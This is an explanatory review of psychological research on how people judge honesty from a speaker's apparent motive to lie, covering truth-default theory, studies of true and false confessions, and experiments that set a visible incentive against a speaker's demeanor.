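# Judging honesty by the speaker's apparent motive to deceive

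## Why people usually believe, and when a motive makes them doubt

Listeners can seldom check a statement when they hear it, so they have to accept or doubt it on other grounds. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied these grounds for decades, focusing mostly on how liars look and sound and less on what a speaker would gain by lying.

Hardly anyone would doubt a colleague who says that the printer is broken. But many buyers would hesitate if a salesman said that a used car had never been in an accident, even if he spoke more smoothly than the colleague and looked them in the eye throughout. The salesman makes money if the buyer believes him, whereas the colleague, as far as anyone can see, gets nothing from a false report about a printer. An apparent motive is a gain like the salesman's, which a listener can see or infer that the speaker could get by deceiving. It need not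 influence the speaker, so even an honest salesman has one.

A lie is a deliberate attempt to create or maintain in someone else a belief that the speaker considers false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, gave their participants this definition of a lie. A veracity judgment is a listener's decision that a statement is honest or deceptive. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, separates cues from demeanor. A cue is a specific behavior that an observer could count or time, such as a glance away or a speech error. Demeanor is the overall impression that many cues give together, such as confidence or unease. Demeanor can mislead. In Levine's example, an honest person on the autism spectrum may come across as deceptive.

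### How well people detect lies

In a typical experiment, a few dozen people watch or hear short statements by strangers, half of them lies, and mark each one as honest or deceptive. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of such research, with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Police officers and other professionals did about as well as students.

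The gap between truths and lies comes from a lean toward belief. Judges called roughly 57% of the messages honest, although only half were. Researchers call this truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are, and they measure it as the share of messages that people judge honest. Because of it, the 54% figure depends on the mix of statements. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes a simple model, built with Hee Sun Park, that makes the dependence explicit:

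accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

If half of all statements are true, a listener who correctly judges 61% of truths and 47% of lies is right 54% of the time. If nine in ten were true and the two rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise to just under 60%, but a listener who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Truth bias therefore looks much less like a defect where lies are rare than in a laboratory where half the statements are lies.

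Watching more closely does not help much, since liars and truth tellers behave so much alike. *I Told You So!*, a January 2026 paper, summarizes the largest review, in which DePaulo and colleagues (2003) examined 158 possible signs of lying across 120 studies. Nearly three quarters had no relation to deception, and most of the others had a weak one. Gaze, the sign people trust most, has essentially no value. Higher vocal pitch and wider pupils may be real signs, but the philosopher Peter Graham writes in *Deception detection research* that they separate liars from truth tellers far less well than height separates men from women, and height alone does not settle a person's sex. What people say is somewhat more informative than how they move, because liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often.

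People can do better than 54% if they use structured interviews or score transcripts against a checklist. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reviews literature reporting that people who use these methods can reach about 70%. But the methods take time, and a buyer on a car lot doesn't have such a checklist.

### Truth-default theory and the projected motive model

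Levine proposed truth-default theory in 2014 to explain these results. It holds that in ordinary conversation people believe what they hear without considering deceit at all until something triggers suspicion, which is a stronger claim than that they lean toward belief. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a short account of the theory's origins, Levine describes first attributing truth bias to lazy or flawed thinking. Levine later came to see it as useful, and replaced "bias" with "default" in the theory's name partly for that reason. Communication would stall if listeners had to check every sentence. Since most people are honest most of the time, the habit of believing usually leads to true beliefs, though it also lets the occasional liar succeed.

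Levine's favorite evidence comes from a deception that researchers often use in experiments, in which an assistant poses as another participant. Levine (2021) points out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so their accuracy at catching this lie is near zero, far below 54%. This is a good example, but it doesn't show what the participants were thinking. Someone who briefly wondered about the stranger and decided that he or she was probably genuine would have behaved in the same way.

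That second description is close to a rival view, Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account, in which people make an informed guess rather than start from an automatic default. When they have no telling evidence about a particular statement, they rely on their general knowledge that people mostly tell the truth. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare the two theories and find that they agree on many predictions about behavior but disagree about the process behind it. Under either theory, listeners should trust a speaker less when they can see that the speaker would gain from lying. That motive could interrupt a default or be one more piece of information in a guess.

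Truth-default theory is really a bundle of smaller theories, and the projected motive model is the one that deals with such gains. It takes the form of a short argument:

1. People deceive for a reason. When the truth serves their purpose, they tell it.
2. Listeners know this about other people.
3. So a listener who sees nothing for the speaker to gain by deceiving infers that the speaker is honest.
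4. A listener who does see such a gain becomes suspicious.

In the popular essay *When to believe lies*, Levine applies the reasoning to himself. He says that few readers will seriously suspect he made up the theory he is describing, and that he has no reason to misrepresent his own ideas.

It is more logical to trust a speaker who has no motive to lie than to suspect one who does. If nobody lies without a reason, then a speaker who has no reason is not lying. But having a reason to lie doesn't imply that a speaker is lying, or even that they probably are. The car may never have been in an accident, in which case the salesman can make the sale by telling the truth. The buyer can see only that the salesman would want to say the same thing either way. How much doubt this warrants depends on how many cars are damaged and how many salesmen with a damaged car would admit it, and the buyer can't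 learn either from the motive alone.

A listener may also fail to see a motive that exists. Perhaps the colleague jammed the printer with a private job and does not want anyone to look inside. The projected motive model describes how people judge honesty from the motives they attribute to a speaker, without implying that their judgments are right. It predicts that they will miss lies whose purpose they cannot see.

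Tests of the model need to distinguish passive belief from an active judgment of honesty. Someone who goes to find another printer because a colleague says this one is broken has probably made no judgment about the colleague at all. A study participant who has to tick "honest" or "deceptive" must make one, and the question itself brings deceit to mind. The 57% of messages that judges call honest therefore measures how far people still lean toward belief once they are thinking about deceit, not how often they believe by default. This lean, known as truth bias, shrank but did not disappear when Steven McCornack and Levine warned participants in 1990 that they might hear lies. Asking participants to judge a speaker who has no motive to lie likewise tests whether people infer honesty when they think about it, which is not quite the same as showing that, left alone, they would never have thought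 about it.

The other distinction is between a motive that makes a listener suspicious and a motive that convinces the listener that the speaker is lying. Levine gives motives both roles. Sánchez and colleagues, who list the theory's propositions, report that people can become suspicious when they believe the speaker has a good reason to lie. Other triggers are shifty behavior, contradictions, a clash with what the listener already knows, and a warning from a third party. Strong enough suspicion leads the listener to examine the message, and the speaker's motive can then be one of the grounds for deciding that it is a lie. For example, a buyer who is suspicious of a salesman's commission might ask for the repair records, find them clean, and believe the salesman's claim after all. Another buyer might decide from the commission alone that the salesman is lying, and walk away. Suspicious people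 may also turn to the speaker's face and voice, so when someone who knew the motive and watched the speaker gives a "deceptive" verdict, it could have come from either.

There is some direct evidence that apparent motives make people more suspicious. In one experiment in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (2024), 102 people rated their suspicion trial by trial, and the researchers tested every combination of four possible influences on the ratings. What the other player stood to gain helped explain suspicion, as did the statistical likelihood of that player's report and the participants' own conduct in the game, where they lied in 23% of trials on average. The last result fits the idea that people judge others partly by their own conduct. Apparent motive is therefore one influence among several, even when people cannot see each other's faces.

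### What people say they rely on

People hardly ever mention motives when asked how they spot lies, even though motives seem to affect their judgments this much. For *A World of Lies* (2006), the Global Deception Research Team asked 2,320 people in 58 countries, "How can you tell when people are lying?" Almost 64% answered that liars avoid eye contact, and 28% that liars are nervous. Gaze was the most common answer in 51 of the 58 countries. Situational cues, incentives and other motivational factors together made up 0.33% of the answers. That is about 37 of 11,157 answers, so at most about 1.6% of respondents mentioned any of these factors.

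A second survey used a fixed questionnaire and brought the total to 75 countries. In it, 72% agreed that liars make less eye contact. It can't be used to check why motives were missing from the first survey's answers, because all ten items asked how liars act, speak or tell their stories, and none asked what they stand to gain. The wording of the first survey's open question may also have influenced the answers. Some collaborators found the question hard to translate, so the team rephrased it for them to ask about the "signs (or indications or clues)" that people use. Respondents may not have thought of a motive, such as a commission, as a sign. The team acknowledged that its wording might have cued the responses.

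Yet the same question could have drawn answers about evidence or witnesses, which people often mention when they recall actual lies. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002), whose study Graham describes in detail, asked 202 American students to think of a lie someone had told them and say how they had found out.

| How the students discovered the lie | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Information from a third party | 32% |
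| A combination of methods | 31% |
| Physical evidence | 18% |
| The liar's confession | 14% |
| The liar's behavior alone | 2% |

Most of the discoveries came well after the lie, often days or weeks later. Park and colleagues warned against relying on the exact percentages, since neither the students nor the lies were a random sample. The general pattern has mostly held up. Across four studies that Masip and Sánchez combined in 2019, 82% of the indicators people reported were unrelated to the liar's behavior and 17% were related to it. A later study by the same two researchers did not find this difference.

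Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero (2015) asked 22 Spanish police officers and 22 other residents how lies can be detected, and most of the answers concerned behavior. When they then asked the same people how they had detected a particular lie, most of the answers concerned evidence, informants and confessions. Detecting lies in these ways had not changed their belief that behavior gives liars away. The Global Deception Research Team speculates that this belief comes from parents everywhere, who want children to think that a lie will show because parents cannot always be there to check. On this account, people repeat the idea that liars look ashamed and avoid eye contact as a moral lesson, rather than because they have observed it. This would explain why so many cultures share a false belief.

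People do pay attention to behavior, although they evidently tend to catch liars by other means. Judges often disbelieve speakers who fit the stereotype of a liar. Sánchez and colleagues had 25 students report every lie they detected over ten weeks. When the students already suspected a lie, 14 of the 44 strategies they described involved looking for behavioral cues, and 23 involved looking for other information. Most of the strategies they found useful were among those 23.

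The recollections also don't show that people rely on motives, which appear as rarely in them as in the world survey. Park and colleagues sorted their answers into seven methods of discovery, and none of the seven was seeing what the liar had to gain. One plausible reason is that people name whatever confirmed the lie, even if a motive first made them suspicious. Someone who doubts a friend's excuse because it is a little too convenient, and then hears the truth from a third party, will name the third party when asked how the lie came out. Questions about lies that people caught also leave out every honest speaker they wrongly doubted, and every statement they believed because nobody seemed to gain from it, which is where the projected motive model predicts that motives have most of their effect.

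Asking people what they rely on therefore won't settle the matter. An experimenter has to keep the speaker's behavior as steady as possible, change what the speaker would gain by lying, and see whether judgments of the speaker's honesty change too. Levine, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair were the first to test the model this way, in 2010, with students who confessed to cheating or denied it.

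## Confessions and denials of cheating

Someone accused of cheating has an obvious reason to deny it falsely, whereas a false confession seems only to hurt the person who makes it. If listeners judge honesty by apparent motive, they should believe nearly every confession, even a false one, and be less sure about denials. Levine, Kim and Blair tested this prediction in *(In)accuracy at detecting true and false confessions and denials* (2010). They gave students a chance to cheat, because they wanted speakers who really had or had not cheated and who decided for themselves whether to lie about it.

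### The trivia game

As Graham describes it, each student came to a laboratory for what was supposedly a federally funded study of teamwork. The student's partner claimed to be another participant but was working for the researchers. The session then went as follows:

1. An experimenter told the pair that they would play a difficult trivia game and earn five or ten dollars for each correct answer.
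2. After the second question, someone came in to say that there was an emergency at the experimenter's home and that she had to take a call on the other side of the building. She ran out, and three doors banged shut one after another as her footsteps faded.
3. The partner pointed to a folder that seemed to contain the answers and suggested looking inside, since they could make a lot of money. The partner added that the choice was the student's and that either way was fine.
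4. The experimenter stayed away long enough for the student to look up the answers, then came back and finished the game.
5. A second experimenter interviewed the student on camera and asked, among other things, whether the student had cheated.

Students who cheated had good reason to deny it. In *NSF Truth and Lie Video Collection*, a note for researchers who want to use the recordings, Levine points out that money was at stake, universities punish cheating, and the research had federal funding. Levine adds that the researchers know for certain who cheated, and that the students chose freely whether to cheat and whether to lie. Their free choice addresses a common criticism of other experiments, that speakers who lie because an experimenter tells them to are merely acting.

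Of the first 126 students interviewed, 96 played fair and said so, 12 cheated and confessed, and 18 cheated and denied it. The researchers also needed false confessions, but nobody who had played fair confessed to cheating. Levine therefore asked these students to record their interviews again and confess falsely, and seven agreed. Unlike the cheaters who denied it, these seven lied at a researcher's request and had nothing to fear if anyone detected the lie.

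### How often judges believed each kind of statement

Another 127 students watched 27 of the recordings, which included all four kinds, and judged whether each speaker was lying. The table's last column follows from the one before it, because a judge who is wrong about a lie has believed it.

| Statement | Source of the recording | Judges were right | Judges believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True confession | Original interview | 95% | 95% |
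| False confession | Second interview, on request | 12% | 88% |
| Honest denial | Original interview | 56% | 56% |
| Dishonest denial | Original interview | 53% | 47% |

The four accuracy rates average (95 + 12 + 56 + 53) / 4 = 54%, the same figure that Bond and DePaulo found. The judges were nearly always right about true confessions and nearly always wrong about false ones, but these two results cancel out in the average, which makes the judges seem only slightly better than guessing.

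Judges believed about 92% of the confessions and 52% of the denials, a difference of 40 percentage points. Whether a statement was true changed the rate of belief by only about 8 points. Judges could hardly tell true confessions from false ones, and they were not much better with denials.

Despite the visible motive to lie, the judges believed about half of the denials, only a little below the 57% of statements that judges believe in typical experiments. The gap in belief between confessions and denials therefore comes mostly from unusual trust in confessions, and only a little from unusual distrust of denials. The judges could have trusted the denials more, since most of the students who denied cheating had not cheated.

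### Whether motive explains the difference

These results fit the projected motive model, but a verdict of "honest" or "deceptive" does not show what motive a judge had in mind, and the researchers inferred it from the kind of statement. A judge who believed a confession may have thought, as the model claims, that nobody would gain by inventing one. Or the judge may have known that people who confess are usually guilty, without considering what this student might gain. False confessions are probably rare because people seldom gain from them, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A better test would give some speakers a visible reason to confess falsely, such as protecting a friend, and see whether judges believed them less.

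Confessions and denials also differ in their wording. Ali and Levine (2008), in *The language of truthful and deceptive denials and confessions*, used software that counts types of words to compare transcripts of people whom researchers had tempted to cheat. The denials had shorter sentences, more negations, fewer past-tense verbs and more present-tense verbs than the confessions. This is roughly what one would expect, since a person who confesses has an event to recount, while a person who did nothing has little to add to "no." An account of opening the folder and copying the answers may sound more convincing than a bare denial, even to a listener who never thinks about motives.

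Ali and Levine also found differences between liars and truth tellers. Liars, for instance, spoke longer and expressed fewer negative emotions. But these differences did not match those in earlier research, so they are unlikely to help anyone spot lies in other situations.

A more obvious weakness is that the false confessions were staged. The seven students were being interviewed for the second time and had no punishment to fear, so they may have seemed more at ease than a real false confessor would. Seven is also a small number of speakers. If most of them happened to have an honest demeanor, that coincidence would have affected the judgments of all 127 judges.

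But a large difference remains even without the staged tapes. Judges believed 95% of the true confessions and only 56% of the honest denials, although both came from the original interviews and all of these speakers were telling the truth. The students who confessed had cheated and those who honestly denied it had not, so the two groups may have come across differently. However, the students who staged confessions had not cheated either, and judges believed 88% of those confessions, 32 points more than the honest denials. Neither staging nor differences between cheaters and non-cheaters can explain both gaps, so something about confessing itself evidently makes people believable, whether it is the lack of an apparent motive to lie or the content of what they say.

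### Confessions by prisoners

If people believe confessions because they see no reason to confess falsely, they should believe a confession to a crime at least as readily as one to cheating, since the speaker has more to lose. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) collected confessions to crimes for *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* from men in a Massachusetts prison, who received $20 each. Each man described on camera the crime that had put him there. He also made up a confession to a crime he had not committed, with a couple of minutes to prepare from a one- or two-sentence summary of what another inmate had done. The researchers then made a tape of ten different men, five telling the truth and five lying, about crimes such as armed robbery and car theft. In all, 61 students and 57 police investigators either watched the tape or heard only the sound.

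Their overall accuracy was 53.9%, which is typical. But they believed only 64% of the true confessions and 56% of the false ones, far fewer than in the cheating study.

In *‘I'd know a false confession if I saw one’*, Honts, Kassin and Craig (2013) followed the same procedure with 20 young men aged 17 or 18 in Idaho juvenile facilities. Transcripts of the confessions were read by 259 students, and 142 others watched or listened to recordings. The readers were right 48.9% of the time and the others 56.8%, an average of 52.8%. True confessions averaged 441 words and false ones 304. The readers apparently did not use this difference, since they believed slightly more of the false confessions than of the true ones.

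| Who confessed, and how judges followed it | True confessions believed | False confessions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the trivia game, on video | 95% | 88% |
| Adult prisoners, on video or audio (Kassin and colleagues) | 64% | 56% |
| Young prisoners, in transcripts (Honts and colleagues) | 57% | 59% |
| Young prisoners, on video or audio (Honts and colleagues) | 63% | 50% |

Judges believed the prisoners' confessions, true and false combined, between 56% and 60% of the time. This is close to the 57% for statements of every kind, so the prisoners gained almost no extra trust by confessing. The projected motive model would predict a much larger gain.

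The researchers requested the false confessions in all three studies, so staging does not explain why the prisoners fared worse than the students. The judges' expectations may explain it better. The prisoners' judges knew that some of the statements were false, and every statement was a confession, so anyone who took the instructions seriously had to reject a few. Judges of the cheating tapes could expect just as many lies but look for them among the denials. Kassin and colleagues also prompted the judges to consider false confessions by asking whether each man was guilty or was "innocent of it and telling a false story."

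The judges may even have seen a motive for false confessions, since a prisoner has a reason to lie when a researcher asks him to. A judge who guessed that this had happened would no longer find a false confession puzzling. Neither study can show whether judges thought this way, because the judges reported only whether they believed each confession and how confident they were.

The police investigators' judgments provide some evidence that expectations matter. Investigators judged 65% of the confessions true, compared with 55% for the students. Almost all of the difference came from the false confessions, of which investigators believed 67% and students 46%. The more years investigators had served, the more false confessions they tended to believe. Investigators were also more confident than the students, but less accurate.

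Earlier research had found that police tend to disbelieve suspects who deny a crime. Kassin and colleagues reason that a general tendency to see lies would have made police doubt the confessions too, and conclude that police tend to presume guilt instead. The projected motive model could explain why police disbelieve denials and believe confessions, since a guilty suspect gains by denying the crime and an innocent one appears to gain nothing by confessing. But it does not explain why the investigators and the students differed, since both could see the same motives.

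In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues showed the video to 20 new investigators and 21 new students and told them that half of the confessions were true. The investigators now believed 51.5% of the confessions and the students 49.5%. The prisoners' incentives were the same as before, but learning how common false confessions were on this tape removed the investigators' extra trust. This fits Street's adaptive lie detector account, in which people make an informed guess. Outside a laboratory, though, listeners hardly ever know the exact share of lies in advance, so they may rely more on motive.

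### Why innocent people confess

Truth-default theory assumes that people do not deceive without a motive, and under the theory, a liar's confession is a good way to catch a lie. The theory works best if false confessions are rare, because listeners who relied on confessions would make many mistakes if innocent people often confessed. In *The relative frequency of true and false confessions and denials* (2023), Levine reexamined 485 interviews from various versions of the cheating game. In some versions, the interviewers accused the students or confronted them with made-up evidence. True confessions were frequent, but false ones were not.

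Levine undertook the reanalysis because other experiments on false confessions conflict with the theory, which might therefore not apply to confessions. In *Studying Confessions* (2023), for example, researchers gave 91 students an opportunity to cheat and later accused all of them. Of those who had not cheated, 17.9% confessed. The British Psychological Society describes a round of cheating interviews in which the questioner threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, and suggested that cheating for money would not be so bad. All four cheaters among the 33 students confessed. None of the other 29 did, whereas about five would have at the rate in *Studying Confessions*.

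Some experiments have produced far higher rates of false confession. Saul Kassin and Jennifer Perillo accused people of crashing a computer by pressing the ALT key. When another person in the room claimed to have seen it happen, 80% of the innocent participants confessed, according to PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights*. Some of these confessions may have been honest mistakes, because it is easy to press a key without noticing and participants could have come to believe the witness. Truth-default theory makes predictions about deception, so honest mistakes do not count against it. An innocent student in the trivia game could hardly believe they had opened a folder of answers, which may be one reason false confessions were rare there.

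Levine also suggests that participants may confess falsely because they sense that the experimenter wants them to, or because confessing serves some goal of theirs better than the truth would. If so, false confessions are consistent with the claim that people deceive for a reason. But an observer may not see the reason, and will then take the confession to be honest, as the projected motive model predicts.

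People outside the laboratory have many such reasons. The psychologist Lindsay Malloy led a study of adolescents in custody in the United States, more than a third of whom said they had made a false admission to the authorities. WLRN, a Florida radio station, reported that most of those admissions were meant to protect someone else or to reduce the punishment. The study relied on what the adolescents said, and a young person in custody has an apparent motive to call an earlier admission false. Still, both reasons are plausible, and someone who heard only the admission would not see either of them.

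Interrogators can give innocent suspects further reasons to confess. Kassin and Gisli Gudjonsson's review *The Psychology of Confessions* concludes that the risk of a false confession rises substantially when police isolate suspects, present false evidence, or imply that confessing will bring leniency. An innocent suspect who expects a conviction anyway may decide that confessing is the less harmful choice. Evidence that favors the suspect can have a similar effect. In another of Kassin and Perillo's experiments, an investigator accused participants of helping each other on a test and bluffed about evidence that could clear them. Someone who expects such evidence to clear them later may see little harm in confessing now to end the questioning.

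The Central Park jogger case, which Kassin and colleagues recount, shows that a confession can badly mislead people who do not see the pressure behind it. In 1989 five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed to the rape and beating of a woman in New York, four of them on video. They immediately retracted their statements and said the police had coerced them. Juries convicted them solely on the confessions. Thirteen years later Matias Reyes, who was already in prison, confessed that he alone had attacked the woman, and DNA from the scene confirmed it.

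The boys had an obvious motive to withdraw their confessions and no apparent motive for having made them, so the projected motive model would predict the verdicts. The verdicts do not prove that the jurors reasoned this way. False confessions often contain vivid details that suspects have picked up from others during hours of questioning, and these details alone can be persuasive. The prisoners in the experiments had no such help with their stories, which may be another reason judges doubted them more.

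Listeners might make fewer of these mistakes if they knew how a confession came about. Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) played recordings from a mock crime to 499 people online. Some heard only the confession, and others also heard the interview that led to it. Those who heard the interview were less inclined to think innocent confessors were guilty. Hearing an interview can reveal the pressure on a suspect, but it can also reveal that the questioner supplied the details of the crime. The experiment was mainly about those details, so the improvement may have had little to do with seeing why an innocent person would confess.

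## When judges know the incentive and can also watch the speaker

Judges in the confession studies had to work out what a speaker might gain by lying, and the researchers did not record whether they did. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) showed judges the incentive on video, then tested whether judges would still rely on it when they could also watch the speaker.

### The clock experiment

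Students at an American university came to the laboratory in pairs, one to give instructions and one to speak. The speaker named a favorite and a least favorite high school course and then watched a clock for 15 minutes, which students in a pilot test had found boring. The instructor then told the speaker to describe one of the two courses. The speaker could claim to like it or to dislike it, but one of these claims would be better for the experiment. Speakers who made that claim could leave at once with full credit, while the others would have to watch the clock for another 15 minutes.

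All 32 speakers made the convenient claim. It was true for 16 of them and a lie for the other 16, who said, for example, that they disliked their favorite course. Anyone who knew the instructions could therefore tell who had lied without seeing the speaker.

The researchers filmed both the instructions and the descriptions, and showed them to new students in three experiments. In the first, 61 judges watched each set of instructions and then watched and heard the speaker who had received them. In the second, 62 judges saw instructions and speakers in separate clips, so they did not know the incentive of the speaker they were watching. In the third, 121 judges watched the speakers without hearing them. About half saw instructions and speakers in separate clips, and the rest saw each set of instructions followed by the speaker who had received them.

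| Experiment | What judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Incentive, then speaker with sound | 99.08% |
| Second | Speaker with sound | 58.37% |
| Second | Incentive alone | 97.28% |
| Third | Silent video of speaker | 50.61% |
| Third | Incentive alone | 97.44% |
| Third | Incentive, then silent video of speaker | 76.45% |

Judges who knew only the incentive and never saw the speaker were almost always right about what the speaker had done. By comparison, the best result that Bond and DePaulo found among 292 groups of people judging behavior was 73%.

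### Why the silent video lowered accuracy

Judges who had only the silent video did no better than guessing, yet adding the video to the incentive lowered accuracy from 97% to 76%. Judges would get this result if they followed the incentive for about 55% of the speakers and went by the video for the rest. The averages do not show whether most judges switched between the two in this way or whether nearly half of them ignored the incentive.

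Even so, the incentive remained the strongest influence on their verdicts. They believed 71% of the speakers who had an incentive to tell the truth and 18% of those who had an incentive to lie, a difference of 53 percentage points. Among judges who knew only the incentive, the difference was 95 points. Watching the speaker therefore reduced the incentive's effect by a little less than half.

The judges may have had some reason to doubt the incentive as a guide, because they knew how the experiment worked but not that every speaker had followed the incentive. A judge who expected four in five speakers to follow it, and had nothing else to go on, should still guess that every speaker did, and would score as well as a judge who expected no exceptions. After watching a speaker, this judge could reasonably switch to the opposite verdict only if the speaker's behavior was more than four times as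 likely in someone who had resisted the incentive as in someone who had followed it. Known cues to lying are far weaker than that, so judges who switched were evidently giving the speaker's behavior too much weight.

Bond and colleagues attribute this to a fascination with the idea that liars give themselves away. They argue that people look for signs of lying and hardly ever for signs of honesty. The errors fit this explanation, because the judges took 29% of the truth tellers for liars but believed only 18% of the liars. If the judges had thought their fellow students too principled to lie, they would have erred more in the other direction.

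The projected motive model does not easily explain the 29%. These speakers could escape the clock by telling the truth, so they had no apparent motive to lie, yet judges still thought they were lying that often. Apparently, people who are looking for liars will judge some speakers to be lying even when they see no motive.

The researchers also considered a dilution effect, in which useless information makes people less confident in predictions from useful information. They doubt this explanation partly because the speakers' behavior didn't reduce accuracy in the first experiment, where it was 99%. But the instructions in that experiment mentioned whether the course was the speaker's favorite or least favorite, so a judge who heard the speaker claim to dislike a favorite course could tell that the claim was false without thinking about motives. Judges of the silent videos couldn't hear which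 claim the speaker had made, so they couldn't check it. Dilution therefore remains a possible explanation.

Bond and colleagues suggest that judges in the first experiment used the speakers' words to confirm what the incentive had led them to expect. They add that the words alone cannot explain the high accuracy, because judges who heard the speakers without knowing the incentive were right only 58% of the time. But those judges also did not know which course was the favorite.

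A better test would keep the sound and hide this fact. The instructor might say only that the speaker could avoid the clock by lying, or by telling the truth, without naming the course. Judges would then see and hear the speaker, as listeners usually do, and have to decide how much to rely on the incentive.

### Demeanor once people are suspicious

Truth-default theory could explain why the judges looked at the speakers. The experimenters had asked them to identify lies, so they could no longer believe the speakers without considering deceit. According to Levine, people who then judge intuitively go by demeanor, while people who think more deliberately consider what the speaker says and how it fits the situation. In the clock experiment, deliberate judges should score close to 97% and intuitive judges close to 51%. A mixed group would score somewhere in between, as the judges did. However,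 the theory does not specify how many people will judge in each way, so almost any score in that range would have fit it.

Separate evidence suggests that demeanor strongly affects judges' decisions. Graham describes how Levine went back to the recordings of the cheating game and picked out speakers whom judges had repeatedly found honest or dishonest, whether or not they were telling the truth. Other people then coded how these speakers behaved. Those who seemed honest were confident, friendly and engaged, and they gave plausible explanations. Those who seemed dishonest avoided eye contact, hesitated, fidgeted and sounded unsure.

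Levine calls speakers matched if their demeanor reflects whether they are lying, and mismatched if they are honest but seem dishonest or lie but seem honest. When Levine showed judges recordings of each group, the judges were highly accurate with matched speakers and did very badly with mismatched ones.

Some of this follows from how Levine chose the recordings. If earlier judges disbelieved an honest speaker, later judges who react the same way will do badly on that speaker too. But the agreement between judges also means that an honest person who makes a bad impression on one listener will probably make it on others. It is less clear from the experiments how much of the impression comes from looks and voice, because Levine includes plausible explanations among the marks of an honest demeanor but elsewhere treats plausibility as part of a statement's content. The silent videos in the clock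 experiment removed that content, and what judges saw still changed their verdicts.

Matched speakers may be hard to read in other messages. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analyzes more than 45,000 judgments of speakers who each gave several messages. Some messages were easier to judge correctly than others, but no speakers were easier to judge overall. One would expect this if people's demeanor stays much the same whether or not they are lying, because someone who always seems honest is easy to judge when telling the truth and hard to judge when lying. Differences in the judges' ability explained less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy.

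### Street's alternative

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, explains the same judgments without assuming that people believe by default. He distinguishes individuating information, which is about the particular statement (such as how detailed it is), from context-general information, which is about the situation (such as the belief that salespeople often lie). People use individuating information when it is good and rely more on context as it gets worse. Context usually favors belief, but where people expect lies, it should make them lean toward disbelief. In support, Street notes that truth bias shrinks when judges can answer "unsure".

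Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others’ Hidden Thoughts*, tested this with 80 people, who read about players in a fictitious trivia game. All the players had supposedly denied cheating. Because the game was made up, the researchers could decide how much each of four behaviors revealed. For example, players who spoke in a higher-pitched voice might be telling the truth 70% of the time. Participants learned these rates by guessing and getting feedback. They were then told either that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, or that it was so hard that most must have cheated.

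When a behavior was uninformative, participants judged 67% of the denials honest if they thought the game was easy and 41% if they thought it was hard. The difference shrank as the behavior became more informative. One model that the researchers fitted to the results combines behavior and context by Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in odds, the chance of honesty divided by the chance of lying:

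odds of honesty = odds from the behavior × odds from the context

The researchers estimated that participants treated the context as indicating about 60% honesty for the easy game and 40% for the hard one, or odds of 1.5 and 0.67. A behavior that reveals nothing has odds of 1, so the model returns the same 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. A behavior that accompanies the truth 80% of the time has odds of 4. The combined odds are then 4 × 1.5 = 6, or 86%, for the easy game and 4 × 0.67 = 2.67, or 73%, for the hard one, so the gap falls to 13 points. A rival model, in which people use only the more informative of context and behavior, fitted individual participants about equally well.

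These participants had learned exactly how well each behavior distinguished lies from truths. Nobody watching a stranger's face can know that, so the clock experiment is a harder test of Street's account, and the account does poorly. If people use the best information they have, participants in the clock experiment should have followed the incentive and ignored the silent video.

Street acknowledges the problem and gives two replies. First, he says accuracy was still fairly high, so using behavior was not misguided. This is unconvincing, since the video was useless by itself and judges did far better without it. Second, he says that an incentive and a speaker's behavior are both individuating, and his account does not cover how people choose between two pieces of individuating information. He suggests that people may favor behavior because it is more vivid than an incentive. That may be right,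 but his theory still does not explain how people choose between motive and demeanor.

Street also allows that people can be wrong about how informative a cue is. This is probably the best explanation within his account, given how many people around the world believe that liars avoid eye contact. On this explanation, people combine information sensibly but greatly overrate one part of it.

Other evidence suggests that people neglect good general information when they have something more specific to examine. Bond and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schul and others told judges that at most a third of the events they would see were deceptive, and gave them evidence that this was true. The judges would have been right at least 67% of the time if they had called everything truthful, but they scored below 60%. Kassin's police investigators, however, became less trusting of confessions after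 learning that half were false. People can evidently use such information, but not reliably.

### Whether distrust makes people rely on false cues

Suspicion could make people worse judges if it leads them to study a speaker's behavior. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, argue that distrust makes people think harder about the signs they associate with lying, many of which are false. They had 93 students watch eight people deny stealing $100, four of them truthfully. The researchers had some students squint as they watched, to induce distrust, and the others open their eyes wide, to induce trust. In a pilot test with 24 people, those who squinted trusted strangers in photographs less.

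In a second study, 54 students each watched one silent video of a different kind, and a third group received no instructions about their eyes. Students in both studies rated how deceitful the speakers were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study and condition | Rating of liars | Rating of truth tellers |
|---|---|---|
| First study, squinting | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| First study, eyes wide | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| Second study, squinting | 3.19 | 5.31 |
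| Second study, eyes wide | 3.05 | 2.89 |
| Second study, no instructions | 3.86 | 3.63 |

In both studies, students who squinted rated truth tellers as more deceitful than liars. In the second study, they also reported what they had based their judgments on. Those who squinted at a truth teller mentioned more false cues, such as averted gaze, than those who squinted at a liar, which partly explained the difference in ratings.

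Levine objects that false cues cannot have this effect. Gaze has no connection with lying, so someone who relies on it will be right about half the time. To do much worse than guessing, people would need a cue that points strongly the wrong way. Stel and colleagues propose that hand movement is such a cue, because liars move their hands less while observers expect them to move more. But the real difference in hand movements is small, and the reversal in the second study was enormous. Levine adds that training people to look for the wrong cues does not lower their accuracy below chance.

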